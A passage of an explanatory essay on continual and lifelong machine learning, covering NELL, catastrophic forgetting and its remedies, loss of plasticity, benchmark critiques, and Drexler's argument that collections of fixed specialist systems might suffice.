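NELL had more than 4,100 tasks and over a million constraints. Most of the tasks were narrow, such as using the words around a phrase to decide whether it names a city, or using its spelling to decide the same thing. NELL began with about a dozen examples of each category and relation, and about 500 million web pages. In every round, its components proposed new facts, another component accepted the best-supported ones, and all of them then retrained on the enlarged collection of facts.

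Mitchell gives an example of why the constraints matter. A program given a few examples of cities may learn that the phrase "live in" comes before a city. When it then reads that someone lives in denial, it labels denial a city, and from that it learns that "traits such as" also introduces cities. It goes on to label anxiety and selfishness as cities. A program that is also learning to recognise emotions, and has a rule that nothing is both an emotion and a city, can reject denial as a city and so avoid the later errors. Here the tasks help each other by ruling out mistakes, which is a different benefit from the shared features in Baxter's theorem.

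Earlier learning did not always help NELL. It once classified internet cookies as baked goods, and because people write about deleting both cookies and files, it then classified computer files as baked goods too. This was negative transfer within a single system, since one wrong fact became evidence for another.

The first published results show such errors building up. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, report that NELL accepted 242,453 facts in its first 67 days. They checked samples of 100 facts and estimated that 90 per cent of the facts from the first third of the run were correct, 71 per cent from the second and 57 per cent from the last. At that stage NELL never withdrew an accepted fact. Each round also left harder material for the next, because the most frequently mentioned facts are the easiest to find.

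Later tests were more encouraging. The team retrained the program on twelve versions of NELL's collection, from 2010 to late 2016, and had people judge about 11,000 of the resulting predictions. The program read more accurately when trained on later versions. By July 2017 NELL held about 117 million candidate facts, but it had high confidence in only 3.8 million, or about 3 per cent. Accuracy varied widely by category. For rivers and body parts, well over 95 per cent of its thousand most confident answers were correct, but for capital cities and authors in machine learning, well below half were.

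NELL did improve over nearly seven years, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from one task helping another. During that time the team gave it more web pages and new components, and people sent in tens of thousands of corrections. Nobody ran a second NELL without the constraints for the same period. The team credits the constraints with most of the success, which is plausible because a program that learns from a dozen examples can go badly wrong when it has nothing to check its answers against.

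The team reported several shortcomings in NELL. It could not detect when it had finished a task, and kept looking for new countries for a year after it had stopped finding any. Some of its parts, including the procedure that picked out noun phrases, could not learn, and the team feared that any fixed part could eventually cause a plateau. NELL also could not reason about time or space. Mitchell adds that it could not understand individual sentences in any depth and had no goals of its own.

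Mitchell considers it a fundamental difficulty that a program learning mostly without labels can measure whether its conclusions agree with one another, but not whether they are true. Agreement rates offer a partial solution. If two classifiers make errors independently, at rates e₁ and e₂, they agree with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂. Three classifiers give three such equations, which is enough to work out all three error rates without labelled examples, provided each classifier does better than chance. Classifiers that read the same web pages rarely make fully independent errors, but a version of the method with a looser assumption estimated accuracy to within 0.01 on average across 15 of NELL's categories. As of the team's last full account, NELL did not yet use the method.

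NELL eventually stopped. A US defence contract paid for part of the work from October 2012 to April 2017, according to Mitchell's final report, *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017). The project's home page lists no facts newer than September 2018, and its Twitter account none newer than February 2019. That February and March, users of the *NELL* forum on Google Groups reported that the server was down. This does not count against Mitchell's thesis, which concerns what people must build to understand learning. But after about nine years of reading, NELL, the most often cited example of never-ending learning, had not shown that learning could continue without people to maintain it.

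### Many tasks together, or one after another?

NELL mostly learned its tasks at the same time. Baxter's theorem also concerns tasks learned together, and Thrun's methods could use every earlier picture at any time. None of this work shows that a learner benefits from learning its tasks in sequence.

Rich Caruana, also at Carnegie Mellon, argued in the same period that learning tasks together is better. In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, he trained networks to steer a simulated car from a single line of a road image. Some networks learned only to steer, while another also learned eight other tasks, such as finding the edges of the road and counting its lanes. The best steering-only network had a steering error 19 per cent higher than that network's. In photographs of real doors, networks that learned a single task did 35 to 45 per cent worse at locating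 the doorknob and at telling single doors from double ones than networks that learned tasks together. Easier tasks gained little, and on three of the nine road tasks the benefit was under 1 per cent or slightly negative. Caruana admits that the only way to know whether extra tasks will help is to try them.

Caruana explains how training on tasks together can help a network learn a feature they share. Suppose two tasks both depend on a feature F that is hard to learn. The answer to the first is yes if A or F is true, and the answer to the second is yes if A is false or F is true. When A is true, the first answer is always yes, so only the second shows whether F is true. When A is false, only the first does. A network trained on both tasks therefore gets information about F from every example, rather than from just some of them.

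Learning tasks in sequence loses part of this benefit, because an early task cannot gain from a later one unless the learner goes back to it. Caruana adds that someone has to choose the order, that the approach is hard to extend to many tasks, and that new learning tends to erase old. Earlier work on passing knowledge from one network to the next had made learning faster but the results no more accurate. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results with rotated digits suggest the same.

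The order of tasks matters when one task supplies the material for another. For its first six months, NELL only sorted phrases into categories and relations. The team then had it look for general rules, such as that an athlete usually plays the sport their team plays. NELL found these by searching the facts it had already collected, so it could not have begun with this task. According to Mitchell, the rules also helped NELL's reading, because they suggested facts it had not yet read and added new constraints on its reading. However, people decided when NELL was ready for the new task.

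Learning tasks in sequence may also be unavoidable, because a robot or an office assistant can't train on jobs that nobody has thought of yet. Testing whether earlier learning helps then requires comparing three learners on the same new task with the same few examples: one that learned earlier tasks in order, one that trained on those tasks together, and one that starts fresh. Recent results with language models don't always allow this comparison. For example, Tablan and colleagues' note-keeping model repeated the same bank tasks, so its improvement is little evidence of how much practice at one job helps with a different one.

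## Why did research turn to preventing forgetting?

In most experiments of the 1990s, the learner could go back to its old examples whenever it needed them. A neural network that learns tasks in sequence often keeps only its weights, not the old examples, and training on a new task changes the same weights that store what it learned from earlier tasks. A network that has lost its earlier knowledge has little to transfer, so it made sense to tackle forgetting first. Forgetting then became the main thing researchers measured.

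### How one task overwrites another

Suppose the office assistant scores each message for urgency using two weights. It adds the deadline weight if the message mentions a deadline and the newsletter weight if the message is a newsletter. Both weights start at 0. Task A is to score mail from colleagues, in which a message with a deadline should score 1. Training raises the deadline weight to 1 and leaves the newsletter weight at 0, because none of these messages is a newsletter.

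In task B, the assistant scores newsletters, and "offer ends Friday" should score 0 but at first scores 1. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Both weights affect the score equally, so both fall by the same amount until they cancel, at 0.5 and −0.5. The assistant now scores newsletters correctly, but a colleague's deadline scores only 0.5. Weights of 1 and −1 would have worked for both tasks, but training on newsletters alone did not produce them, because the newsletters contain no evidence that the deadline weight matters elsewhere.

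In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe this effect can be in a real network. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it got them all right, then on the 17 that include a 2. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the first set fell from 100 to 20 per cent. After ten rounds it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth the network could not answer any of the original sums.

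People forget more gradually. In an older experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs faded slowly. Rats may be more like the network. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8. When the interval went back to 40 seconds, they adapted no faster than they had after the first change. But rats that had learned both intervals during the same period could switch between them quickly.

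The underlying problem is a trade-off between stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to learn something new. A list that stores each answer separately is stable, but it can't answer a sum that isn't on it. A network can answer new sums because all its examples share one set of weights, and French identifies this sharing as the cause of the forgetting. Some early remedies made each example use only a few of the network's units. This reduced interference between examples, so the networks forgot less, but they also generalised less well.

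French also reports evidence that the loss is not always complete or inevitable. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly. In subjects with many regularities, a network that first trained on a random sample of the whole subject did not forget catastrophically when it learned more.

### Penalties, replay and extra capacity

Researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind revived interest in the problem with a method that makes important weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called it elastic weight consolidation. A large network can usually perform task A equally well with many different settings of its weights, so there is probably a setting nearby that also works for task B. The method looks for one in three steps:

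1. Train the network on task A and record the final value of each weight, θ*ᵢ.
2. Estimate each weight's importance, Fᵢ, which measures how sharply the error on task A rises when that weight moves away from its final value.
3. Train on task B, but minimise the following quantity instead of the error on task B alone:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary error on task B, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The second term pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, and it pulls harder on the weights that matter most to task A.

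The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how probabilities should change with new data. The data from task A make some settings of the weights more probable than others, and those probabilities become the starting point for task B. They are too complicated to calculate exactly, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate them with a bell curve around each weight's old value. The curve is narrow where F is large, and its logarithm gives the squared penalty.

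In the mail example, F is positive for the deadline weight and zero for the newsletter weight, which task A did not use. The table compares the method with plain training and with an equally strong penalty on both weights, using λ = 4.

| Training | Deadline weight | Newsletter weight | Colleague's deadline (should be 1) | Newsletter's deadline (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
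| Then task B, no penalty | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Then task B, equal penalty | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Then task B, elastic weight consolidation | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern with handwritten digits. They made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in one fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the old tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned a long sequence of tasks with only a modest rise in its error rate.

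They then tried sets of ten Atari video games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Plain training never learned more than one game at a time, and its total stayed below 1 out of a possible 10. With the penalty, the program learned several games, but it also had a component that recognised which game it was playing, as well as a few reserved weights and a separate store of recent play for each game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) later repeated the digit experiments in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting and found that it makes new tasks slightly harder to learn.

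Replay is a simpler remedy. The developer stores some examples from task A and mixes them with the new ones during task B. In the mail example, one stored message from a colleague is enough. Whenever training lowers the deadline weight, replaying that message raises it again, and only weights of 1 and −1 give both messages the right score. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for many tasks because the store has to grow with the number of tasks. Savage (2022) adds in *Learning over a lifetime* that old data may be private, or its owner may not want to share it indefinitely.

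A developer can also freeze the old weights and add new units for each task. If the deadline weight stays at 1, training on newsletters can change only the other weight, which settles at −1. Ring's program CHILD had already grown its own network in a similar way in 1994. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes some later methods that keep the network the same size and reserve part of it for each task. Freezing fully protects the old task, but the network either keeps growing or eventually runs out of room, and later experience cannot correct a mistake in a frozen part.

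### How forgetting became the main score

Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind defined continual learning as the ability to learn consecutive tasks "without forgetting how to perform previously trained tasks". They called the lack of methods for this a key barrier to artificial general intelligence. Their definition is narrower than the one Silver, Yang and Li gave in 2013, which also requires a lifelong learner to use its old knowledge to learn new tasks better. A network that learned task B without forgetting task A, but got no help from task A in learning task B, would meet only the DeepMind definition.

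Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argued for the wider goal. She created the Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which funded research in the field through DARPA, the US military's research agency. She told Savage that AI so far "is really not intelligent", because a network trains on one data set in advance and cannot improve over time. Like Chen and Liu's statement, this is partly a claim about what the word "intelligent" means.

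Siegelmann also made a practical case for preventing forgetting. A self-driving car's network might have learned from a billion examples of driving. If its developers then train it on 200 examples of an accident they want to prevent, it may learn from those but forget what it learned before. This is a good reason not to train on the new examples alone, but a weaker reason to avoid joint training on the old and new examples, which would also solve the problem.

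Siegelmann's own remedy was a form of replay inspired by dreaming. The network replays a few abstract features from its upper layers, so it does not need to store any old data. Siegelmann expected this to help with old situations and also with transfer to new ones, the original aim of lifelong learning. For example, a car driving on ice in Massachusetts could combine what it knows about ice in Michigan with what it knows about snow on Massachusetts roads.

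The standard tests left much less room for transfer. Researchers needed sequences of tasks to compare methods, and they usually made them by dividing up existing image collections. *GDumb*, a 2020 critique by Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, describes the most common example. Researchers split the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, starting with 0 and 1 and ending with 8 and 9. They train the network on each pair in turn, then test it on all ten digits.

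A network's score at the end of such a sequence depends mostly on how well it remembers the earlier tasks. Each pair of digits comes with about 12,000 training images, enough to learn the task from scratch. In Thrun's experiment with shoes and sunglasses, most of the advantage of earlier learning had disappeared after 20 pictures. The shuffled-pixel tasks offer even less to transfer, since each needs a different solution. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found, however, that their network reused some of its later layers across these tasks.

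Results also depend heavily on what information the network is given during the test. In the comparison by Prabhu and colleagues, the ten digits were split into five tasks of two digits each. Elastic weight consolidation scored 98.6 per cent when the network was given the pair each image came from, but 19.8 per cent when it had to choose among all ten digits, about what a network would score if it could recognise only the last two it had learned. The second test is closer to real use, because an office assistant would rarely have a label showing which of its past jobs a message belonged to.

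### GDumb and the missing cost of computing

Prabhu and colleagues built a deliberately crude program to test how much the specialised methods were achieving. GDumb, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", stores a limited number of examples as they arrive. When its memory is full and a new example belongs to a category with too few stored examples, it deletes a random example from the largest category to make room. To make predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples, so it carries no weights over from one task to the next.

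GDumb beat most of the methods designed for these tests. With 500 stored images of digits, it reached 91.9 per cent accuracy on all ten digits, compared with 87.6 per cent for the best competing method. With 1,000 stored pictures from CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, it scored 61.3 per cent and the best competing method 49.3. In one comparison, GDumb trained in 60 seconds, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method took 5,238 seconds on a faster processor.

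GDumb also lost some comparisons. When Prabhu and colleagues divided the 100 categories of a larger collection, CIFAR-100, into 20 tasks, GDumb averaged 45.2 per cent and a method called BiC averaged 63.8. But when the network started with 50 categories and then gained one at a time, GDumb averaged 58.4 and BiC only 47.1. The pictures were the same in both tests, so the ranking depended on how the researchers had divided them.

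GDumb showed that a program could do well on many of the field's tests while carrying nothing forward except a small sample of old images. Those tests were therefore poor evidence that a method accumulated knowledge. The result does not show that learning in sequence is pointless, because GDumb is a form of joint training and would be an awkward way to run a robot that has to learn and act at the same time. In a 2024 follow-up, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues found that the features networks learned in sequence were worse than a fixed random transformation of the pixels, chosen before the program had seen any data.

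The field's tests also made the debatable assumption that storage is a tighter limit than computation. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, examined 77 papers from four recent conferences. All but three limited how many old examples a method could store, and most of the methods stored none. More than half of the papers never mentioned how much computation the methods needed. Yet a company that trains models on its own servers can often keep its old data, and wants to avoid the expense of training on all of it again.

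Verwimp and colleagues, a group of 20 researchers that includes Liu, describe five practical problems for which they consider continual learning unavoidable:

- correcting a model's mistakes or outdated facts without disturbing the rest of its knowledge
- adapting a general model to one person or profession
- learning on a small device
- retraining more cheaply by starting from the existing model
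- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards and penalties that follow its actions

In one example, researchers updated a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017 with articles from 2018 and 2019. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by 10 per cent on the new articles but rose by 5 per cent on those from earlier years. With every year weighted equally, the model was worse overall after the update.

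Most of these cases show that continual learning would save money, not that it is necessary. Verwimp and colleagues accept that a developer with all the data and enough computing power could correct a model by retraining it from scratch. Their case is stronger for small devices. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner that sent pictures of people's homes, some of them sensitive, to its manufacturer for labelling. A robot that must adapt to one home without sending out pictures has to learn on the device, which may have room for very little old data.

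### Networks that stop being able to learn

A long sequence of tasks can also damage a network's ability to learn new ones, which is a problem even if nobody needs the old tasks again. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They paired up 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, a network went through 1,200 small training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder over time, so a fall in accuracy would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

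The networks reached up to 88 per cent on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no intermediate layers, and some did worse. Dohare and colleagues tried many network designs and training settings. These choices affected when the decline began, but performance declined severely across a wide range of them.

In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five categories of images from CIFAR-100, then added five more at a time. They compared it with a fresh network trained on the same categories. The experienced network was more accurate at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 categories, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Forgetting could not explain this result, because the network kept all its old training images.

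The problem can appear even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-shaped robot learned to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed at every attempt. Many units in the declining networks had become dormant, meaning that they almost never responded to anything, and others did nearly the same job as one another.

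The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of these units while ordinary training goes on:

1. At each update, calculate how much every unit contributes to the next layer, by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. Keep a running average.
2. Among the units that are old enough to judge, choose a tiny fraction with the lowest averages.
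3. Give each of them new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change does not immediately affect the network's answers.
4. Protect the new units from replacement until they have had time to become useful.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, this method replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates, and it removed the loss of plasticity entirely. It also gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks. An older technique that penalises large weights also worked well on ImageNet, and the network trained with it kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. This suggests that training on many earlier tasks can help a network learn new ones, provided it stays able to learn.

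The experiments do not resolve the conflict with stability. On the ImageNet tasks, Dohare and colleagues tested each network only on its current pair of categories, so they did not measure what it remembered of earlier pairs. The running average in continual backpropagation also covers only about the last hundred updates, so a unit that was very important for an old task could look useless during a new one, and the method might erase it.

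Dohare and colleagues also chose the settings for their ImageNet comparison, such as how far each update moves the weights, by picking those that gave the highest average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks. Nobody could tune a system in use this way, because it would have to run through its whole lifetime several times before the best settings were known. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) argue that such lifetime tuning has held back research on programs that learn from rewards. They propose tuning a program on a small percentage of its lifetime and then keeping the settings fixed. In 2025 they developed the argument into a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

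Their experiments show how much a short tuning period can affect the results. A standard program, DQN, learned to catch falling objects with a paddle while the researchers swapped two parts of its view every 10,000 steps. When they tuned it on the first 100,000 of 10 million steps, it did well during that period, but then its performance collapsed. The learning rate that worked best in the short trial was ten times higher than the one that worked best over the whole run. Another program, tuned briefly on making a simulated four-legged robot walk, learned almost nothing when the task changed to running.

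Most of the methods designed to preserve plasticity improved performance under these stricter conditions, which suggests that lost plasticity was part of the problem. Mesbahi and colleagues recommend one version of normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network on a similar scale, but Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation increased the loss of plasticity. The two groups used different tests, and possibly different versions of the technique, so it is too early to say that either is right in general.

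Dohare and colleagues could not study plasticity loss systematically in large language models, because a single training run costs millions of dollars. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studies the problem in these models. It measures plasticity by whether a model that has trained for a long time can still improve on new data within a fixed training budget.

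### How researchers define the problem in 2026

Researchers had generally assumed that a network trained on tasks one after another would match one trained on them together, if it forgot nothing and remained able to learn. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, tested this with handwritten digits. In the first task, a network learned to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images. In the second, it learned to tell digits up to 4 from larger ones in very noisy images. The final test was to tell odd from even in noisy images, which required the distinction from the first task and the ability to read noisy images from the second.

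To rule out forgetting, Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after each task and gave a simple classifier the features from both copies. A network trained on both tasks together still did better. The network trained in sequence had learned to handle noise, but mainly for telling small digits from large ones. Joint training also did better when the researchers randomly split an ordinary image collection into four parts, so that the kind of data never changed.

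Hess and colleagues call this benefit co-observation. It supports Caruana's argument from the 1990s that training on tasks together can reveal features that neither task would reveal alone. Two saved copies are not quite the same as one network with combined knowledge, but they found that this difference had little effect. Their results also suggest why replay works so well. Replay trains the network on old and new examples together, while methods that only preserve what the network has already learned, presumably including elastic weight consolidation, cannot recover a feature it never found.

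Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, question whether a learner should try to retain everything it learns. They measure its average error over its lifetime, testing it at each point on the data that come next. Suppose the office raises its limit for expense claims from 200 to 300 euros. If an assistant keeps training on all its old claims, its memory of the old limit will lead it to refuse some claims that the office now accepts.

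Lanzillotta and colleagues compare a learner that trains on all the data so far with one that starts afresh at each new task, giving both the same number of updates. For each task,

Transfer efficiency = average error of the fresh learner − average error of the joint learner

A positive figure means that the old data helped. They help most at the start of a task, when the fresh learner still makes many mistakes. But if they conflict with the new data, the joint learner remains biased after the fresh one has caught up, so beyond a critical task length the old data do more harm than good. In a test where the tasks drifted gradually, a learner that used a limited window of past data did better than both.

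The value of remembering therefore depends on what the learner will need later. If old tasks will return, or new ones will resemble them, the learner should keep its knowledge, and Lanzillotta and colleagues do not dispute this. The language model's decline at predicting old news mattered only if somebody still needed it to handle old news. But a learner can rarely know in advance which of its knowledge it will need. Lanzillotta and colleagues propose that it should predict this and revise the prediction as it goes, which turns forgetting into another learning problem.

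Others want a much broader test. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, call avoiding forgetting and preserving plasticity "necessary but not sufficient" for lifelong learning. They list ten desirable properties, including the ability to learn skills before any reward makes them useful, to connect an action with a much later consequence, and to stay within fixed limits on memory and computing. The learner should also learn in one continuous run, without resets or being told when one task ends and another begins. Meinert and colleagues know of no published test in which a single system showed all ten properties. They admit the list is opinionated, and a system could reasonably count as a lifelong learner without meeting all of it. Still, it brings back much of what Ring and Thrun wanted in the 1990s, including transfer.

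Hou and colleagues widen the definition differently, by also counting changes outside the weights, such as new notes or a growing library of skills. Forgetting then becomes partly a problem of storage and search, since a new note doesn't have to overwrite an old one.

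## Would a collection of narrow systems be enough?

A network that learns only one task has no earlier tasks to forget. A developer could avoid most of the problems of learning in sequence by training a separate system for each job and leaving it unchanged afterwards. If a large enough collection of such systems could do all the work people want done, lifelong learning might save money but would not be necessary.

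### The case for specialists

People know in advance most of the jobs they want a machine to do. An office that wants help with expense claims can collect examples, train a model on them, and test it on other claims until it makes few enough mistakes. If the office already has five such models for different jobs, it can train a sixth without changing the others, so nobody has to test them again. If the new model fails, the office can switch it off and keep using the rest. If a single system learned the six jobs one after another, the office would have to retest it on all of them after every change.

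Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that specialists will also do better work. A system has limited capacity and computing power, and each unrelated task uses up some of both. Tasks can also require conflicting changes to the same weights, so that learning one makes the system worse at another, which is called negative transfer. And planning is much easier when a program handles only a narrow range of situations, because it can rely on regularities that don't hold everywhere.

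Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its developers designed and trained it for that one purpose, and it set a new standard of accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry could match a specialized system at proteins, unless it developed separate specialized parts.

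They also challenge the comparison with people that Chen and Liu rely on. In their view, people are specialists too, good mainly at what mattered for survival. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, yet programmers can fairly easily write a program that plays much better.

The conclusion about proteins and laundry is plausible, but the general argument for it is weaker. It relies partly on the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over all possible tasks, and partly on the point that finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave nothing for each. But nobody needs a machine that does infinitely many tasks, and a system that learns a long but finite list of related ones may gain more than it loses by sharing what they have in common. AlphaFold shows how good a specialist can be, but it had no generalist rival with the same data and computing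 power.

### Drexler's comprehensive services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the most complete version of the objection. Drexler's model is called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program. A self-driving car, for example, combines services for seeing, predicting and steering. In this model, general ability comes from the whole pool of services, so no single system needs to have it.

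A fixed pool would fail as soon as someone asked for something new, so Drexler includes the service of developing new services. Suppose the office moves into a building with a laboratory and wants help with safety checks, which none of its models can do. In Drexler's model, the work might go like this:

1. One service works out what the office wants and asks about anything unclear.
2. Others propose a design, gather data and train a candidate system.
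3. Separate critics look for weaknesses, and testers try the candidate out before release.
4. The new system goes to work as a fixed product, while a monitoring service collects errors and complaints from every office that uses it.
5. The development services use these reports to build and test the next version.

The product that checks the laboratory never has to learn anything after its release, and the development service can write a new system instead of changing itself. Drexler thinks people overlook this possibility because learning and competence always go together in human beings. He imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or an injury. The scientist could still solve hard problems, and everyone would still call that intelligence. The example supports the claim that competence can outlast learning, but the scientist spent years learning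 first, so it doesn't show that competence can arise without learning.

This model relies mainly on the development service for its generality. Drexler writes in his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) that "Automated service development is general intelligence". Whether the model is an alternative to lifelong learning therefore depends on how that service works.

### Fixed products and the people who retrain them

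The objection that narrow systems are enough is easiest to defend for AlphaFold and chess programs, because their tasks stay the same. A given protein will fold next year much as it does now, and the rules of chess rarely change. A program that does either task well will keep doing so without further training.

Driving is different, because roads, vehicles and habits change. Drexler uses it to show how fixed products can still benefit from experience. In 2019, Tesla was producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. The company pooled the cars' experience and used it to develop better software for all of them, so the cars improved without learning individually. This approach is known as fleet learning.

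N cars can collect a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car also falls to 1/N. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they collect as much experience in one day as a single car would in about 270 years. A car that learned only from its own driving could not compete. A company that trains centrally can also test each new version before any car uses it.

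Cursor's frequently retrained coding assistant works in a similar way. Both products are narrow, and their weights stay fixed between updates, but their developers keep training them. These successes are good evidence that a machine doesn't have to learn while it works, but they give little reason to think that learning can stop, except for tasks that don't change, such as chess.

### Rare events, coordination and waste

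Liu's main argument for learning on the job was that nobody can list in advance everything a car may encounter. Fleet learning addresses much of this problem, because an event that one driver sees once in a lifetime may happen to some car in a large fleet every day. Drexler calculates that if the developer promptly corrects each new kind of error, any particular car in a fleet of N has at most about a 1/N chance of being the one to encounter it.

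A correction sent to the other 99,999 cars comes too late for a passenger killed by the first car's mistake, and some situations, such as the quirks of one family's house, never occur anywhere else. A car that learned by itself would not necessarily do better, because it would also meet the situation unprepared. To do better, it would have to learn during the event, as Liu's car does when it watches others drive safely over a black patch. General knowledge from elsewhere may be more useful. Drexler notes that children chasing balls are rare on roads but common on playgrounds, so a driving system should draw on a broader model of how people behave.

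A collection also needs a way to choose which system to use. A customer's message may contain both a complaint and a request for a refund, and nobody labels it with the right model. Making this choice can be the hardest part of the job. In the digit tests that Prabhu and colleagues ran, elastic weight consolidation did well only when it was given the pair of digits to choose between.

Drexler treats coordination as one more service. He suggests representing every task and every service as a point in the same space, so that a program can send each task to the nearest service. If no service is near enough, developers should build one there. He also cites a translation system with thousands of small expert networks and a component that sent each sentence fragment to several of them. The design allowed a thousandfold increase in the system's capacity, and the experts specialised without anyone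 assigning them a subject. But the experts were trained together as one system, so this is weak support for combining models that different teams have trained separately.

Combining systems that all keep learning is harder still. In *Teaching AI to learn*, a Transformer article on continual learning, Liu warns that several learning systems running in parallel can become very hard to control, because when something goes wrong, nobody knows which system caused it. With fixed specialists, an engineer can replay the same message through each one and find the fault.

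Separate training is most wasteful because every specialist has to learn what related specialists have already learned. Baxter's theorem suggests that this waste can be very large when the tasks are closely related. People also repeat design work. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, estimates that a typical project involves at least fifty design decisions, such as the type of network, how fast it should learn, and when to stop training. Kriuk gives no survey to support the figure and accepts that good default settings remove much of the work, but people building hundreds of specialists would have to repeat whatever remains for each one.

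Drexler has two answers. The first is that some bodies of knowledge have little to do with each other, so a company loses almost nothing by training its chemists and accountants separately. The second is that specialists can share components where their tasks overlap. A program that only translates, for example, can learn from books on every subject. Both answers are reasonable, but under the second, the specialists no longer learn in isolation. They are built on common knowledge, and somebody has to decide when and how to update that knowledge.

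### Does the learning move to the organisation?

A developer that keeps producing new specialist systems seems to be doing something very like lifelong learning. Defenders of specialist systems come close to agreeing. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure a system's intelligence by how quickly it learns new tasks, and they expect fast learners to need generic knowledge about the world before they specialise. Like Thrun in the 1990s, they care most about how easily a system learns its next task.

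If a developer keeps its old data, its trained components and a record of what went wrong, and uses them to build its hundredth specialist system with less effort than its first, then the developer and its products together meet the 2013 definition of a lifelong learner, even though no single product does. If people do most of this work, the learner is the organisation, and the machines could not take on a new job by themselves. If AI services do it, the learner is a machine, though a much larger one than a robot or a chatbot. In 2019, Drexler expected people to remain necessary for some time, because even automated searches for better network designs needed someone to define what to search.

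But an automated developer with fixed weights could build every specialist from scratch, without learning anything from the earlier ones. If its methods were good enough and each new job came with enough data, the collection could keep growing indefinitely. This would be extremely wasteful, and the methods might fail on an unfamiliar kind of job. Still, the argument about organisations doesn't show that it is impossible, and if it worked across the whole range of human jobs, it would be a counterexample to the claim that general ability requires lifelong learning.

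The objection therefore defeats the claim that every machine in use must keep learning. It is weaker against the claim that learning must continue somewhere, because jobs change and new ones arrive. Whether that learning must build on earlier learning depends mostly on how expensive it is to start from scratch each time, at least until someone finds a job that no developer could train a system to do from scratch.

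### Are systems that do not change safer?

Some researchers would prefer fixed systems even if learning ones were cheaper. Drexler points out that developers can test a stable product extensively before release. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, government institutes today test fixed versions of models for dangerous abilities, and their results hold until the developer releases the next version.

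Transformer reports that Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who works on continual learning, told a World Economic Forum panel in Davos in January 2026 that students of machine learning learn to regard mixing training and testing as "almost a sin" (Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* summarises the panel). A test is informative only if the system stays the same afterwards. If a model keeps learning from its users, its earlier safety tests may no longer be valid.

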